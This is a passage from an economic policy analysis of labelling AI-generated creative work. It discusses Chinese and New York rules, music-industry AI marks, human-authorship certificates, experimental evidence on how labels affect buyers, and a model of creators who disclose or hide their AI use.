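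China's rules cover more kinds of work. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) apply to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, with no exception for art. AI services must put a hidden label in each file, and also a visible one on types of output listed in an earlier regulation. People who publish AI content must declare it.

Platforms then give viewers one of three warnings: that a file is AI-made, if its hidden label shows this; that it might be, if only the user says so; or that it is suspected to be, if the platform finds other traces of AI. Because detectors are imperfect, these graded warnings suit them better than a single verdict would. But a user may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, provided the service explains the user's duties and keeps a record for at least six months. Caixin Global's *China Enforces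 AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that companies including DeepSeek and the video platform Douyin had introduced measures to comply when enforcement began on 1 September 2025.

New York's law is much narrower but more directly related to a particular job. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), advertisers must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" they actually know is in an advertisement. The term means an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable one. Violators face a penalty of $1,000 the first time and $5,000 each time after that. Audio advertisements are exempt, so the law does not help voice actors. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties* says that the law took effect on 9 June 2026, that it is the first such state law, and that similar legislation is pending in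 California.

### The record industry's marks

On 10 July 2026, record companies' trade bodies, the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA and other groups announced two voluntary marks for recordings. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) defines a track as "AI-Generated" if AI made all or most of its creative elements, and as "AI-Assisted" if people performed the lead vocal and main instruments but AI supplied some expressive elements. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Music Is Already Here* describes the proposed designs as a capital "AI" for the first and a small "ai" for the second.

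The marks don't cover lyrics, composition, music videos or cover art. A band could sing an AI-written song, release it with an AI-generated cover and need neither mark, so the scheme does more for singers and players than for songwriters or illustrators. Apple Music's Transparency Tags, by contrast, cover the track, composition, artwork and video separately. Record labels and distributors apply the tags themselves, and Apple plans to make them compulsory for new releases, according to PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?*.

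No streaming platform had adopted the industry's marks when Rareform Audio's *Music Industry Proposes New AI Labels for Streaming Platforms* described the scheme that month. Interspace Music's *DiMA, Suno, and Deezer Respond to AI Music Labeling Proposal* reports that Deezer offered to support an industry-wide system, while Suno wanted to leave the decision to artists and platforms. Suno has an interest in the decision because most of what its users make would carry the capital "AI" label.

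### Certificates for human-made work

A certificate puts the burden of labeling on people who work without AI. The Authors Guild, for example, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on a book if they declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking.

Certificates for human-made work have an advantage over AI labels where a lot of AI work goes unlabelled, because a missing certificate doesn't reassure listeners that a song is human-made. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible. A labelling scheme that misses many AI songs may therefore help those songs pass as human.

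Certificates can also protect authors from suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, explains that readers lose trust in AI-written text mainly when they think some of what they're reading is AI-made and can't tell which. In one experiment, people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Those told that a profile was AI-written trusted it less, but only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Novelists who write their own books face the same problem on Amazon, where readers think some books are AI-made and can't tell which.

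A certifier of human-made work has fewer works to check than the enforcer of a labelling duty, because it can ignore everyone who doesn't apply. At Deezer, a labelling duty would cover about 170,000 new tracks a day. If makers applied for certification for one in 20 of the roughly 95,000 human-made tracks, the certifier would have 4,750 a day to examine, plus any AI tracks submitted as human-made. That is still too many to investigate properly, so a large scheme would have to rely mostly on declarations and spot checks.

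If listeners came to expect a certificate that a human made the song, they would treat music without one as probably AI-made, and every musician would need to apply. This would be a problem for beginners, who often have little proof of how they made a song.

### What people say and what they buy

In Ipsos's survey for Deezer, 80 per cent of respondents wanted labels on AI music, according to ArtistDirect. Some would presumably use the labels to avoid it, but others may only want to know which music is AI-made, and saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to changing what they listen to.

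Experiments come a little closer to a real choice. *Know Your Author* (2026) points out that many studies compare different human and AI works, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the label from the quality of the work. Better experiments keep the work the same and change only what people are told about its origin. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites one in which 565 people judged identical paintings and gave lower ratings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning to those labelled as AI-generated.

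Labels also tell buyers whether a person or an AI made a work, which buyers often get wrong. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people tended to credit the pictures they liked to human artists, whether or not a human had made them. A label might therefore matter most for AI pictures that someone already likes, but the paper leaves open whether a label would change what people choose or how much they would pay.

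A lower rating doesn't always change behaviour. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policy were almost equally persuasive whether they were labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or not labelled. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Both studies concern information, where readers may care only whether a claim is true, while readers of a novel may care more about who wrote it.

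Labels seem to reduce attention on social media. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2025) examined engagement on TikTok after it introduced AI disclosures and ran six further experiments. Disclosure reduced engagement, mainly because users felt less connected to the creator and thought the creator had made less effort. Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports a stronger effect on emotional posts, such as an influencer's sunset, than on informative ones. If buyers behave the same way, labels will help novelists and singers more than people who write product descriptions or make stock images, whose work AI replaces most easily.

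One of the few figures from a real market comes from advertising. In a field test, disclosing AI involvement cut the share of people who clicked on an ad by about 31.5 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If an advertiser expects 10,000 clicks worth 50 cents each, or $5,000, a label with that effect costs it $1,575. Hiring an actor is then the better choice if it costs $1,000 more than generating a performer with AI. For a campaign a tenth of that size, the label costs only about $158, so the advertiser would still use the AI performer if the actor costs $1,000 more.

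With these numbers, New York's $1,000 penalty for a first violation is too low. An advertiser gains $1,575 by hiding a synthetic performer, so it profits even if it is certain to be caught. The $5,000 penalty for later violations works better, because hiding is then profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below about 32 per cent.

The stock-image platform provides the most relevant sales figures, because ad clicks aren't purchases of creative work. Human sellers there lost about a third of their sales of new images even though AI images had to carry a label. Labels may have prevented a larger loss, but they didn't protect photographers as well as a ban might have.

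A better test would randomly choose which buyers see a label and record what everyone buys. *When AI Disclosure Backfires* used this design with 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site, comparing AI and human labels on review summaries. An equally large test with songs or book covers would be far more useful here, since few car buyers are likely to care whether a person or an AI wrote a summary.

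### When makers disclose AI use

Labels depend on sellers telling the truth or getting caught. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform where each creator makes one piece of content and chooses between working by hand, using AI openly and using it secretly. Their profits are:

by hand: (1 − r) − c

AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δc

AI, hidden: (1 − r) × [β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − δc

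The platform keeps a share r of revenue. Working by hand costs c, and AI reduces that to a fraction δ. Human work has quality 1 and AI work has quality v. Viewers value work with an AI label at only a fraction f of its quality, and f varies by creator. The platform detects hidden AI use with probability β. A creator it catches pays a penalty p, and viewers trust her less, which multiplies the value of her work by k.

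In this example, a video made by hand earns $1,000, of which the platform keeps 30 per cent, and costs $500 to make. AI makes an equally good video for $250. The platform catches 60 per cent of hidden AI use, and being caught reduces the value of the work by a further fifth (k = 0.8). The commission, the cost of working by hand, the detection rate and the loss of value from being caught are illustrative values from Wu and colleagues; the cost and quality of AI are invented. The table shows each creator's average profit.

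| Value left after an AI label | By hand | AI, disclosed | AI, hidden, no penalty | AI, hidden, $77 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $200 | $30 | $164 | $118 |
| 60% | $200 | $170 | $232 | $186 |
| 70% | $200 | $240 | $265 | $219 |
| 90% | $200 | $380 | $332 | $286 |

With or without the penalty, the creator whose audience dislikes AI most works by hand, and the one whose audience hardly minds AI discloses using it. The penalty makes one of the two creators in between go back to working by hand and the other start disclosing. In this example, a $77 penalty is just enough to stop everyone from hiding their AI use.

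If creators' audiences are spread evenly between complete rejection of AI and complete acceptance, about 40 per cent of creators work by hand when the platform only labels the AI work it detects. Adding a disclosure duty with the $77 penalty raises that share to 64 per cent. Under a ban that removed every AI video the platform caught, creators who used AI secretly would make an average profit of $30, so everyone would work by hand.

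But the ban deters secret AI use only if AI is fairly expensive. If generating a video cost nothing instead of $250, a secret user would make $280 on average, more than by working by hand, even though the platform removed 60 per cent of AI videos. Neither the ban nor the labelling duty would have this problem if the detector were as accurate as Deezer says its own is.

Wu and colleagues prove that the duty always lowers creators' total profit in their model. In the example, average profit falls from $274 to $245, and an effective ban would reduce it to $200. The platform gains from a duty only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If AI videos were worth twice as much as human ones in the example, the platform would earn more by dropping the duty, and nobody would work by hand with or without it. A duty also leaves viewers worse off when AI work is better than human work,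 because it discourages some creators from using AI.

The model leaves out the harm that labels are supposed to prevent. Competition from AI work doesn't affect a creator's income in the model, so someone who always works by hand earns $200 under every policy. If AI videos took viewers from her, a labeling duty that reduced the number of AI videos could raise her income, and total creator profit might not fall. The model also assumes that a person wrongly accused of using AI can clear her name at no cost, but musicians' disputes with their distributors contradict this.

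### Labels and bans compared

A ban protects more work than a label if the authority can enforce it, but it costs buyers more. In the hypothetical illustration market, a ban returned 300 commissions to illustrators each month and cost buyers $28,000 a month. If labels brought back 12 per cent of those commissions, illustrators would get 36 a month. The clients who returned would give up savings of $60 each, or $2,160 a month, and people would keep all 5,000 of their extra pictures. Clients who kept using AI might lose some customers, but only those who cared how a picture was made.

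Thirty-six commissions of six hours each add up to little more than one full-time job. Labels are therefore a poor substitute for a ban if the aim is to keep an occupation at its present size. They are a better substitute if the aim is to help people who value human work find it. The history of margarine shows the same difference. Shoppers could see from a label what they were buying, whereas the tax on yellow margarine penalised those who knew what it was and wanted it anyway.

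Both a ban and a labelling rule require someone to identify AI work, but mistakes do less damage under a labelling rule. If listeners value a song 30 per cent less because it is wrongly labelled as AI-generated, the musician loses $300 of every $1,000 she would have earned from it, while a wrongful removal under a ban costs her the full $1,000. Wrong labels still do harm. Youbeat mentions research in which people listened less deeply to music labelled as AI-generated even when a person had made it.

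Labels can also stigmatise people who use AI only a little. Across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person who disclosed it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A singer who uses AI for one string part gets the same small "ai" label as a band that uses it for every instrument except the main ones. She might drop the AI part, which could be good for string players, or keep it and omit the label.

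More detailed labels could help. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study of AI-generated news images in which readers responded better when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it did so to save money. Carney and colleagues found that evidence of greater effort reduced the loss of engagement. A credit such as "strings generated with AI, all other parts performed by the band" gives listeners both kinds of information, though few will read it while choosing a song.

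Detailed labels also make buyers more likely to stop noticing them. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* warns that repeated AI notices could frustrate customers, and compares the problem to Europe's data-protection rules. In the opening example, if the share of people who notice a label fell from 60 to 15 per cent, labels would return 3 per cent of AI sales to human makers instead of 12.

A filter avoids most of this problem because the user has to choose only once. A streaming service could let people hide tracks marked "AI-Generated", as Pixiv does with pictures. The filter could also apply to automatic playlists, where listeners rarely look at labels. People who object to AI music would then have something close to a personal ban, and everyone else could keep listening. The default would matter a great deal because many people never change their settings. If the service hid AI songs unless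 a listener asked for them, musicians would get much of the protection of a ban.

Labels can also make narrower bans easier to enforce. Hunters Bay Radio, a community station, excludes all AI-generated music from its playlists and told ArtistDirect that the industry's marks would help it check what it plays.
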